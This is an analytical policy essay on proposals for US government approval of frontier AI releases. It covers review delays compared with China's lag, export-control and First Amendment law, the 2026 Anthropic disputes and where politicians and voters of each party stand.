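The first draft of the 2023 rules might have done serious damage because it required companies to ensure that all training data and outputs were true and accurate, which no developer can do. Singer and Sheehan describe how scholars objected and companies such as Baidu lobbied, and the final version was much milder. In their explanation, China's leaders tighten control when they feel technologically strong and loosen it when they feel behind, and they had just learned from ChatGPT that they were behind.

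Chinese developers then caught up considerably under the milder rules, and DeepSeek's R1 model reached the global frontier in early 2025. This is good evidence against the strongest predictions of harm from approval, because it suggests that a review lasting a few months does not prevent a country from building advanced models.

Chinese companies might have moved even faster without the review. American limits on chip exports slowed them, while state support and protection from foreign competitors helped them. The filing rules apply only to services for the public in mainland China, so a developer can keep training during the review, sell abroad or serve businesses at home. Bit Wise expected some companies to do so. An American rule that blocked every kind of release would leave developers fewer ways to avoid the delay.

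### Where AI differs from all of these

American regulators would have far fewer products to examine than Chinese authorities do. They could study each of perhaps 15 frontier models a year closely, as the FAA does with a new airliner. But if one of five developers stopped cooperating, the regulator would lack information about a large part of the industry, and that refusal alone could shift the market.

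Speed is the greater problem. A drug's formula stays the same for decades, so a ten-month review takes up little of its useful life, whereas a frontier model may lead for only a few months. Mark and Scher favor approval but warn that ordinary administrative procedure may be too slow for AI. Deadlines of a few weeks would solve that problem but would make hurried decisions, like those Carpenter found at the FDA, more likely.

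The FDA and the FAA can also correct a mistaken approval by stopping sales or grounding aircraft, so they can rely partly on use after approval to reveal problems. Their record is therefore a better guide for hosted models than for open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

### Delay and the American lead over China

Opponents argue that even a short review could make the United States lose its lead. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one capability index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also found that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, so delays can also be measured in points of lost progress.

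| Delay | Share of a 4-month lead | Share of a 7-month lead | Share of a 14-month lead | Frontier progress in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days (limited preview of GPT-5.6) | 11% | 6% | 3% | 0.5 points |
| 19 days (withdrawal of Fable 5) | 16% | 9% | 4% | 0.7 points |
| 30 days (longest review under Executive Order 14409) | 25% | 14% | 7% | 1.2 points |
| 90 days (review in the Romney bill) | 74% | 42% | 21% | 3.5 points |

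The 30 days do not include any head start for trusted partners, which would make the public wait longer. Even so, a single delay of a month or less would use up only a modest part of the average lead. A 90-day review would use up most of a short lead.

The American lead over China in late 2026 is probably shorter than its average since 2023. Epoch AI found in May that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January, and Kimi K3 came close to the best American models in July. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford's estimate that the leading American and Chinese models were only 2.7 percent apart in performance. That percentage cannot be converted into months, because a small difference in scores may take a long time to close.

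The estimated gap between Chinese and American models also depends on how it is measured. The pseudonymous commentator scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, points out that progress is visible only when a company releases a model. Suppose American models score 148 in January and 153 in May, and a Chinese model scores 150 in September. The gap is eight months if measured from the January model, which the Chinese model beats, and four months if measured from the May model, which it has not matched. Drawing a straight line between the two American scores gives a gap of about six and a half months.

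The table treats each delay as a single event, but a licensing law would delay every new model. If developers keep building the next model during each review, a 30-day delay shortens a seven-month lead to six months and no further. If each delay also pushes back the next model by 30 days, a company with three releases a year falls 90 days further behind every year, and the lead is gone in about 28 months. The first case is probably much closer to the truth, since a ban on release does not stop research. However, the developer still loses revenue that would have paid for computing power and information about how people use the model.

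Several factors limit how much delaying American releases helps Chinese competitors. Chinese companies that train their models on the answers of American ones must also wait for those releases. They face reviews at home too, and Beijing's take two months on average, twice as long as the federal review. A lead in released products is also different from a lead in what laboratories or armed forces can do, and developers can still use a model internally while it is under review.

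The table also leaves out models that companies never submit. The largest cost Peltzman found came from drugs that never reached the market, which measures of review time would have missed. A developer might drop an open-weight release, or a startup might never train its model because investors fear a refusal. If that happened often, a rule with an average review of only two weeks could still cost more than a 90-day delay.

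## Whether US law allows an approval requirement, and how it could limit abuse

No existing statute clearly lets a federal agency decide which AI models companies may release. The Commerce Department came closest to doing so in June 2026, when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Congress could pass a law granting this power, but the law would have to survive a free-speech challenge. Even a constitutional law could let officials reward friends and punish critics.

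### What export-control law allowed in June 2026

Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a license before a company sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. It can also require one before a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States, which counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Commerce regularly uses "is informed" letters to restrict chip sales to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the June order was new in its breadth.

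The main legal dispute is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, called the legal framework "facially plausible" and considered three things Commerce might control:

- **The weights.** These are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's customers never receive them, so this control would mainly affect the company's foreign employees.
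- **Dangerous outputs.** The rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some hacking tools. A model's answers could arguably qualify.
- **Access to the running model.** This is the weakest case. Export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of American online software, and in January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

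Lutnick's letter restricted all foreign access, so it depended heavily on the third theory. Harvard Law Review notes that Commerce said in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works. Commerce could reply that foreign laboratories can train their own models on Fable's answers. But under its rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program is not a deemed export, even though an expert could reconstruct the source code from it with a lot of work.

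In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the government's strongest argument. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and argue about the technical merits later. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on June 23, but Commerce withdrew the remaining controls a week later, which removed much of the reason for a judge to settle the question.

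Even if courts accepted Commerce's interpretation, export law would be a poor basis for an approval system. It does not cover release to Americans, and it exempts software that is already widely available, so it is least useful for open-weight models.

### Why Congress would have to act

An executive order tells federal officials what to do. It can bind private companies only if the Constitution or a statute gives the president that power. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1952, when it stopped President Harry Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* argues that courts would quickly block a licensing scheme that had no plausible basis in a statute. Trump disclaimed a licensing requirement, but he had no power to impose one anyway, because Executive Order 14409 invoked no specific statute for its review process.

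The Defense Production Act, on which Biden's order relied, would not authorize an approval requirement. Mark and Scher explain that it lets the president put defense orders ahead of other contracts, punish the hoarding of scarce materials and collect information from companies. These powers help the government obtain supplies and are hard to interpret as a power to keep a product off the market. Model weights are also not scarce, since anyone who has them can copy them.

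Two Supreme Court decisions make it riskier for an agency to claim new powers under an old law. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the court required clear permission from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic or political importance, and control over frontier AI would almost certainly count as one. In Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), it told judges to interpret statutes for themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable interpretation.

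A licensing statute would therefore have to name an agency, say explicitly that it can refuse or suspend a release, define the models and dangers covered, and set a standard for the agency's decisions. Congress could leave technical details to the agency, but the ordinary rulemaking process is slow. By Mark and Scher's figures, two White House reviews and a 60-day public comment period can take 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule. Getting approval for the forms that companies must fill in can take another 268 days. Each change to the rules would face these delays, but the approval of individual models would not.

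Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt the agency from these procedures. A complete exemption would remove one of the few chances small developers and outside experts have to object. Congress could instead write the list of dangers and the review steps into the statute, and exempt only updates to tests and thresholds.

### Whether approval would restrain speech

Opponents of an approval requirement can argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers AI models. A prior restraint is a government rule or order that stops speech before it happens, instead of punishing it afterward. Courts presume that most prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified stopping them. Mark and Scher draw a strict test from that case, under which the government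 may stop publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

The government has met that test at least once. In 1979 a district judge blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court decided whether the judge was right.

Courts treat licensing schemes more leniently than outright bans on publication if the schemes have procedural safeguards. Mark and Scher draw four safeguards from a 1965 case about Maryland's film censors and later decisions: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. A scheme that applies regardless of the speech's content needs fewer safeguards, but it must still give officials adequate standards to follow.

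An approval rule needs these safeguards only if releasing a model involves speech. In the best-known software case, Daniel Bernstein needed an export license in the 1990s to publish an encryption program he had written. Courts sided with him because programmers use source code to share ideas. But the appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. Other courts have accepted that code can be speech but still upheld limits on what it does, including a ban on posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs.

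Model weights look more like machine instructions than like Bernstein's source code. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably doesn't protect them, and Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) reached a similar conclusion. An essay in Lawfare disagrees, because a language model is built from human expression and produces more of it. The Supreme Court has not settled the question.

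The case for protecting outputs is stronger. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that people create with a model, as an extension of the user's own speech. Barthold (2026) goes further in *AI + 1A*, arguing that Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and that developers make editorial choices when they select training data and set a model's guardrails. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that social media companies have a right to make editorial choices about which posts to show.

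Moody is weaker support for First Amendment protection of AI than it first appears. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* notes that almost every justice expressed doubt about whether decisions made with AI tools were protected, at least in that setting. In a law review article, Salib argues that AI outputs are not protected speech, because no protected speaker is communicating through them. He would give them the weaker protection that applies to tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers.

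### Why research limits face a harder test than approval

Mark and Scher conclude that approval rules are legally sound if Congress authorizes them and includes the four safeguards. They expect much more legal trouble for a law that made dangerous AI research secret, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons design. Researchers write papers and algorithms for other people to read, so a ban on publishing them would face the test from the Pentagon Papers case. An approval rule would instead restrict a product that happens to produce text, and would allow its release once the developer met the standard.

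Barthold's arguments are the strongest challenge to this distinction. If outputs are protected speech, a regulator that refuses a model also blocks millions of lawful conversations to prevent a few dangerous ones. A test for biological weapons instructions also depends on what the model writes, so a court might treat the rule as a limit on content. The government would then have to pass strict scrutiny by proving that the rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

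Mark and Scher think a narrow rule could pass even this test. They rely on a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. The comparison is imperfect because that ban covered help given to particular groups, not independent advocacy, whereas publishing a model makes it available to everyone.

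The 2025 TikTok case is a closer comparison. The Supreme Court upheld a law that threatened to close a platform full of lawful speech, and it applied a less demanding test because the law addressed foreign control rather than what users said. Benesch's *Supreme Court 2025* (2026) treats the ruling as a sign that rules with only incidental effects on speech are likely to survive. FIRE, a free-speech organization, considers the decision narrow.

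Strict scrutiny would also lead to different results for hosted and open-weight models. If a monitor on the developer's servers can block dangerous requests, refusing the whole model restricts more speech than necessary, so the regulator should approve it on the condition that the developer uses the monitor. Refusing an open-weight model is easier to justify because nobody can impose that monitor on downloaded weights. However, publishing weights is more like ordinary publication than selling access is.

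Mark and Scher are probably right about a narrow statute aimed at measured abilities such as breaking into networks, but they are too confident that approval comes with the necessary safeguards. Supporters want the developer to prove that its model is safe, while the film censorship case put the burden of proof on the government. A law could meet both demands by requiring the developer to supply the evidence and the government to justify any refusal in court. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends such protections whether or not weights count as speech.

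### How officials could misuse the power

Officials could seriously harm a company without refusing it a license, by delaying its approval with more questions while a competitor launched first. The Center for American Progress gives the hypothetical example of a president holding back a model while approving one from a company in which his family has invested. Another of its examples, early access for one party's national committee, would not require a refusal either.

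Companies could also benefit from abuse. Just Security's essay on the June order warns that large developers and officials could decide together who gets the best models, and that both would gain from keeping others out. A company that gains this way would have no reason to sue.

Officials might also demand changes to the opinions a model expresses. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) describes a broad federal effort to influence the values in AI models through executive orders, purchasing rules and other agency actions. The government has considerable freedom to choose what it buys, but if it made a political viewpoint a condition of public release, a court would very probably strike the condition down. The greater danger is an unwritten demand made to a company that needs a quick decision.

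### The dispute with Anthropic as evidence

Critics cite the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic as evidence that officials would misuse a licensing power. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but did not want the military to use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", according to the court opinion quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

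The Pentagon had used two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continuing to use Claude in its systems created a national security risk covered by the law.

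The government therefore has a serious answer to the charge of retaliation. The military can reasonably want tools it may use for any lawful purpose, and a court accepted its view of the risk. But the designation went beyond ending a contract and also restricted defense contractors' use of Claude in their Pentagon work. CCIA, a technology industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling broadens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

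The dispute is weaker evidence about the June export controls, because a different department imposed them under a different law, after a warning from Amazon. But Hegseth publicly celebrated them as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, and Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans to restrict comparable models from other companies. This shows hostility in one part of the government and unequal treatment by another, but it doesn't prove that the hostility caused the unequal treatment. Without written criteria, officials would also find it hard to rule that out.

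### What each safeguard would have changed in June 2026

Most safeguards can apply after an emergency order, so they would not have stopped officials from shutting the models off on June 12, but they would have affected what happened next.

Published criteria would have given the two sides something specific to argue about. If the rule had counted only jailbreaks that added substantially to what attackers could do with other public models, Anthropic's test results would have been a strong defense. A published rule on foreign access might have led the company to verify its customers' nationality before launch. Officials could still write criteria with one company in mind, but the criteria would be public.

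Deadlines would have helped OpenAI more than Anthropic. A firm 30-day limit, counted from officials' first access to GPT-5.6, would have expired at about the time the limited preview began, so OpenAI could have launched to everyone almost two weeks earlier. Anthropic's shutdown lasted 19 days, so the FRONTIER Act's 30-day limit for a hearing decision would have come too late, and an emergency order needs a deadline of days.

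A duty to give written reasons would probably have made the largest difference to Anthropic. Lutnick's letter cited foreign military intelligence, while David Sacks talked about the jailbreak. The duty would have required Commerce to choose its grounds, attach the evidence and say who had evaluated it. Officials could have put sensitive details in a classified section for Anthropic employees with security clearances.

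Court review would have been less certain to help. The 2018 export law exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual statute for challenging federal agencies, which leaves mainly constitutional claims and claims that the department exceeded its powers. Under a licensing law without that exemption, a judge could have suspended the order within days. But judges often defer to officials on national security, and the appeals court ruling on the Pentagon's designation came 206 days after Hegseth's determination, longer than many models stay at the frontier. Congress would have to set a much faster schedule for the courts. It could also let customers sue, since a developer may be afraid to.

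A duty to disclose to Congress would have covered the request to OpenAI, which courts could not easily review because it was not an order. A law requiring officials to answer questions from both parties' leaders on the relevant committees within 48 hours would have made them explain, while it still mattered, why they treated Anthropic and OpenAI differently. The same duty could cover the list of trusted partners. Disclosure would not force Congress to act on what it learned.

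An expiry date would have weakened Commerce's bargaining position. The restrictions on Anthropic applied "until further notice", so Commerce could wait until the company accepted terms that included cooperation on future models. A 14-day order would have lapsed on June 26 unless officials justified renewing it. The terms also need an end date, or a short emergency could give the government lasting influence over a company's later products.

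All six safeguards would fail if officials could avoid them by making an informal request or using another law. The Center for American Progress therefore wants disclosure and court review to apply to any restriction on a model, whatever authority officials use. Congress could also require that any request to delay a release be in writing and expire within days unless officials open a formal review.

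## Where Republican and Democratic politicians stand

Only Congress could write such safeguards into law, and both parties are divided over whether it should. Democrats generally want stricter rules than Republicans. But in September, *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) described lawmakers as "all over the map" even within their own parties. Congress has held few votes on AI, so most of the evidence of where politicians stand comes from bills, letters and how officials used their existing powers.

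### The week Trump dropped his order

The Republican split was clearest in the week of May 18, 2026, when President Trump was about to sign an order on government testing of new models. In an open letter that Monday, more than 60 of his allies urged him to go further. The conservative group Humans First organized the letter. Signers included Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser who hosts the podcast *War Room*, and the activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser. Many of the others were pastors, according to Gizmodo.

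The signers asked for mandatory testing and government approval of potentially dangerous frontier systems before deployment. They pointed out that the government strictly controls nuclear materials and certifies aviation systems, and they wanted the same care for AI that can, or soon will, help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. They also objected to "unelected elites", meaning the heads of AI companies, experimenting on the public without accountability. Humans First is also worried about jobs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*.

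This is the clearest call for government approval from any Republican group, but it only states a principle. The signers did not name an agency, a threshold or a standard for passing, and the best-known of them hold no public office. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* reported that most of the White House took the opposite view. Even the officials who wanted models tested had backed away from requiring approval.

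Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was one of the officials who wanted security checks. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that he led much of the administration's response to Claude Mythos. The order he helped prepare would have let companies voluntarily submit their models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. At least two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, had indicated support. When Kevin Hassett compared the plan to drug approval, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, responded on social media that Trump was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

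David Sacks, a venture capitalist, thought even voluntary testing was risky. He had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in March but kept his influence. He believes federal regulation would slow American companies and help China catch up. Early that week he reportedly told officials he would not oppose the order. On Thursday, May 21, he called Trump and warned that voluntary vetting would become a de facto licensing regime, which a later administration could easily make compulsory. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies build advanced models, also called Trump.

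Trump pulled out about three hours before the ceremony, according to Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026). He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and "I don't want to do anything that's going to get in the way". On June 2 he signed a reduced version of the executive order. A source told Axios that Sacks had secured the shorter review and kept it voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory (*Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026).

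An earlier draft apparently went much further. Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal later described it in a letter to officials, according to 李's *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*, a Chinese-language news report.

| Version of the order | Participation | Government review | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft from early in the process, as the two senators describe it | Mandatory | 60 days, then 75 days of release to selected users | Yes, if the risk was unacceptable |
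| Version Trump declined to sign on May 21 | Voluntary | Up to 90 days | No |
| Order signed on June 2 | Voluntary | Up to 30 days | No |

If the senators are right, some officials drafted a real approval rule in the spring of 2026, and the administration dropped it after executives of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. But Bessent told senators the day after the signing that only a deadline for setting up a clearinghouse on cyber threats had changed since the previous draft, FedScoop reported. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, replied that the draft he had seen was "stronger than strictly voluntary". The two men may have been referring to different drafts, but Bessent's statement also conflicts with the reports that the review had been cut from 90 days to 30.

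### Republicans in Congress

Josh Hawley, whom supporters of approval often count as their main ally in the Senate, now asks for less than Bannon does. His 2023 outline with Blumenthal called for licensing, but their current bill requires only testing. In September 2026 the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote on the bill, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough" (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Hawley said he was glad the administration was already doing some testing informally and wanted to "put a little more process around it". He also plans a bill to make developers liable for attacks by their AI agents (Roll Call, 2026, *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents*).

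Other Republican senators support government testing without asking for a veto. Jim Banks of Indiana praised the June order and wanted the tests to cover AI that can improve itself, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026). Ted Budd of North Carolina argued in his *CAISI Letter* (2026) that the testing center's research makes American developers more competitive. Two House Republicans back stronger bills. Jay Obernolte leads the FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan, and Nathaniel Moran of Texas joined Ted Lieu on the AI Kill Switch Act.

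The Republican proposal closest to an approval requirement was a bill that John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and Ted Cruz spent the summer negotiating with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The draft would have let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and let the developer challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed these terms from Reuters, whose sources included two Senate aides. No text was public, and the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have.

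Cruz attacked "prior approval" in 2025, so his part in this draft looks like a reversal, unless the draft gave officials only the power to prohibit releases, as the Romney bill did. Semafor reported that Cruz described the bill as covering only catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, which would leave out the hacking abilities behind the events of June.

By September 29 the talks had stalled. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement and any committee vote would have to wait until after the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Punchbowl's sources, relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, said one obstacle was Anthropic, which wanted developers to disclose risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to halt models. Anthropic's own June proposal included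 a blocking power, but one version required a court's agreement.

House Speaker Mike Johnson and Trump opposed any new rules. Johnson said AI companies "can self-police", and that a moratorium on development would make the country lose its edge over China. Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who was about to retire, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

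### The rules Republican leaders fought

The same leaders had spent two years removing or blocking other AI rules. Trump repealed the Biden order, and in 2025 Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House passed as part of Trump's budget bill. The Texas Tribune (2025) explained that Cruz had to give the ban a direct effect on the budget to get it through the Senate with 50 votes. He did this by requiring states that wanted a share of $500 million in AI grants not to enforce their own laws on AI models.

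Many Republicans objected to the proposed ban on state AI regulation. Senators Hawley, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Rand Paul of Kentucky wrote to Thune about it, according to Axios (2025). Insurance Journal's *Senate Debates Whether to Adopt Revised State AI Regulation Ban* (2025) reported that seventeen Republican governors asked the Senate to drop the ban, saying it took away their power to protect their citizens. Blackburn negotiated a compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban (Andrews, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*).

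That vote is a poor measure of what senators think about preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban after his deal collapsed, and Tillis cast the only vote against removing it. The governors opposed the ban because they wanted to keep power in the states, so opposing it did not mean supporting federal approval.

Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill, but the bill passed without preemption. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband funds from some states. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so he also asked for legislation. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a four-page outline, one day after Blackburn published her own 300-page draft, according to PYMNTS's *White House Releases Proposed National Policy Framework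 for AI* (2026).

Rules on bias were a particular target. The December order criticized a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms, on the ground that it might force models to give false answers. A letter published by the office of Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, cited an estimate that the law could lead to the loss of 40,000 jobs by 2030. Even if the estimate is accurate, the law covers many ordinary businesses, so the figure is of little use in predicting the cost of a rule for a handful of frontier developers.

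### When these positions fit together

A Republican can oppose all of these measures and still support approval. Keeping weapons from foreign spies and terrorists is a traditional job of the federal government, and an official can refuse a model because it can help make a pathogen without having to decide what counts as bias or whether hiring software treats applicants fairly. Preemption even fits well with approval, because a national license would be less useful to a company that also needed permission from several states.

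Opposition to the Biden order is harder to reconcile with support for approval, but whether they conflict depends on the reason for the opposition. Someone who disliked the order's sections on civil rights, or thought Congress should act first, can consistently favor a licensing law. The positions do conflict if he thought reporting large training runs was too burdensome, because a license applicant would have to report far more. He may have changed his mind since then, and Mythos would be a respectable reason for doing so.

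If even a short delay would make the United States lose its lead over China, that counts more heavily against requiring federal approval than against a state disclosure law, which delays nothing. Politicians who use this argument against California's law but support a federal veto contradict themselves unless they can explain why the veto's delay is acceptable. They could answer that the danger is much greater, but then speed is no longer the deciding consideration.

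Sacks has also contradicted himself. In May he opposed voluntary tests because they might become de facto licensing, but in June he defended the export controls that shut down Fable 5, which were much closer to licensing. The administration was already inconsistent before June. While Trump was declining to sign a voluntary order, officials had reportedly blocked Anthropic from giving Mythos to more companies. Kahn adds that they did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although it was almost as capable.

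Trump's position is more consistent than it appears if he objects more to legal limits on the president than to government control of AI. His remark about existing powers supports this interpretation. It also fits his policy on bias. He opposed state rules against discrimination, but in July 2025 he ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. But this position does not support a licensing law, which would bind officials as well as companies.

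### Democrats who want a law

Warner offered the Democrats' most developed Senate proposal on September 29, the day Trump met AI executives at the White House. His bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards. Developers would have to report security incidents and give the board access to a new model at least 45 days before release. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes a bill closer to mandatory testing than to approval.

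Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Cruz objected, so there was no recorded vote. He said the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, that he would prefer a role for "independent judges", and that a federal standard also had to deal with state laws. The next day he blocked a bill by Blackburn that would have let people sue over AI-generated deepfakes, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

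Brian Schatz of Hawaii cosponsored Warner's bill, and Andy Kim of New Jersey spoke in support of it. Schatz doubted that companies preparing for the largest stock-market listings in history would regulate themselves at their shareholders' expense. In 2025 he testified that the leading Democratic bills stopped short of requiring preapproval. They still do, although their sponsors now insist on binding rules.

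Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, wants independent testing and opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is weak. Klobuchar said any deal must require developers to work with government experts to test their models. Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who votes with the Democrats, wants to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence rather than just require approval, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). In September he and Bannon both appeared at the Pro-Human AI Assembly in Washington.

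### Democrats who distrust the people now in charge

Many Democrats who want a law object to how the Trump administration has controlled releases without one. On August 3, five of them (Senators Warner, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly) wrote to six senior officials. They accepted that officials may have had real security concerns about Fable 5, but called the process opaque and unpredictable. They asked which laws the government relied on when it informally told a company to change a model, and how a company could respond to the evidence against it. They wrote in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that a proper review process "requires a statutory framework".

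The senators also argued that sudden restrictions drive customers to Chinese models, citing a Chinese AI lab whose share price roughly doubled after the June shutdown. This is weak evidence, because share prices reflect investors' expectations and this one may have risen for other reasons. The same argument could also be used against Warner's bill, whose 45-day review period is longer than the 30 days in Trump's order. The senators' best reply is that customers can plan around a fixed review period, but not around a shutdown with a few hours' warning.

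In an October letter, Warren and Blumenthal asked for the unpublished testing framework, earlier drafts, records of officials' meetings with technology companies, and a list of 31 questions that the White House had reportedly sent to the industry. They also asked what the government would do if a model failed its tests, and set a deadline of October 19. Gold (2026), in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*, saw the letter as part of a sustained push for answers.

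Outside groups also wanted the administration's AI testing framework made public. A coalition called for its release in a September 9 letter, published by ARI, but conceded that there might be good reasons to keep some portions secret. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. Officials then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

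Democrats who distrust the administration have made proposals that would give it more power. Warner's board would sit inside the Commerce Department, which imposed the June controls and whose testing staff were told to report informally to the White House, according to PBS News. Passing his bill now would give more power to officials he considers unpredictable. Published standards and a right of appeal would limit that power, but making board members hard for the president to dismiss would limit it more.

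### Democrats with other priorities

Requiring approval for frontier models would not help workers rejected by hiring software or children who become attached to older chatbots, so Democrats who care most about such harms tend to put other laws first. Edward Markey of Massachusetts has proposed an AI Civil Rights Act against discrimination by algorithms. Warner and Hawley introduced a bill in 2025 to make companies report layoffs caused by AI. According to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026), Schatz and Cruz are leading the CHATBOT Act, which would require AI companies to offer family accounts that let parents control how children use chatbots.

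These priorities can conflict with a frontier safety law because Republicans usually want preemption of state laws in return. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws on AI development for three years, and the Thune–Cruz–Klobuchar draft would also have overridden state laws. In November 2025, during the fight over the defense bill, Markey and Warren urged other Democrats to reject any version that gave technology companies "a multi-year holiday from state oversight". For Democrats who rely on the states to protect workers and children, a federal safety law on those terms could do more harm than good.

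Warner argued the opposite on the Senate floor, saying that if Congress fails to get safety right, it may miss its chance to address workforce, liability and national security issues. Congress can work on several bills at once, so the disagreement matters most when a safety law would replace state protections.

### What the midterms change

Democrats won the midterm elections in November 2026. According to Sanders, AI became a major issue all over the country during the campaign. When the new Congress meets in January 2027, all bills from the old one will expire, including the FRONTIER Act, the AI Kill Switch Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

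The most immediate change is in oversight. The party that controls a chamber chooses its committee chairs, who decide which bills get a hearing and can subpoena documents that officials refused to provide when senators asked for them. Before the election, Lieu had privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats took the House. Such a committee could demand the testing framework and question officials about the June restrictions, though the administration could fight a subpoena in court.

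Democrats still cannot pass a licensing law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 House members if everyone votes. An approval law before January 2029 would need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto. The most likely bargain remains a federal safety law in exchange for limits on state laws, and Democrats can now ask for more in that trade.

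## What voters of each party say, and why Republicans back approval

Republican voters are much less divided over government review of AI than Republican politicians are. Most want the government to check advanced models before release, and in several polls large majorities would let the government block a dangerous model. Most also support most of the other AI rules that pollsters have asked about, so their support for approval is part of a broader support for regulating AI.

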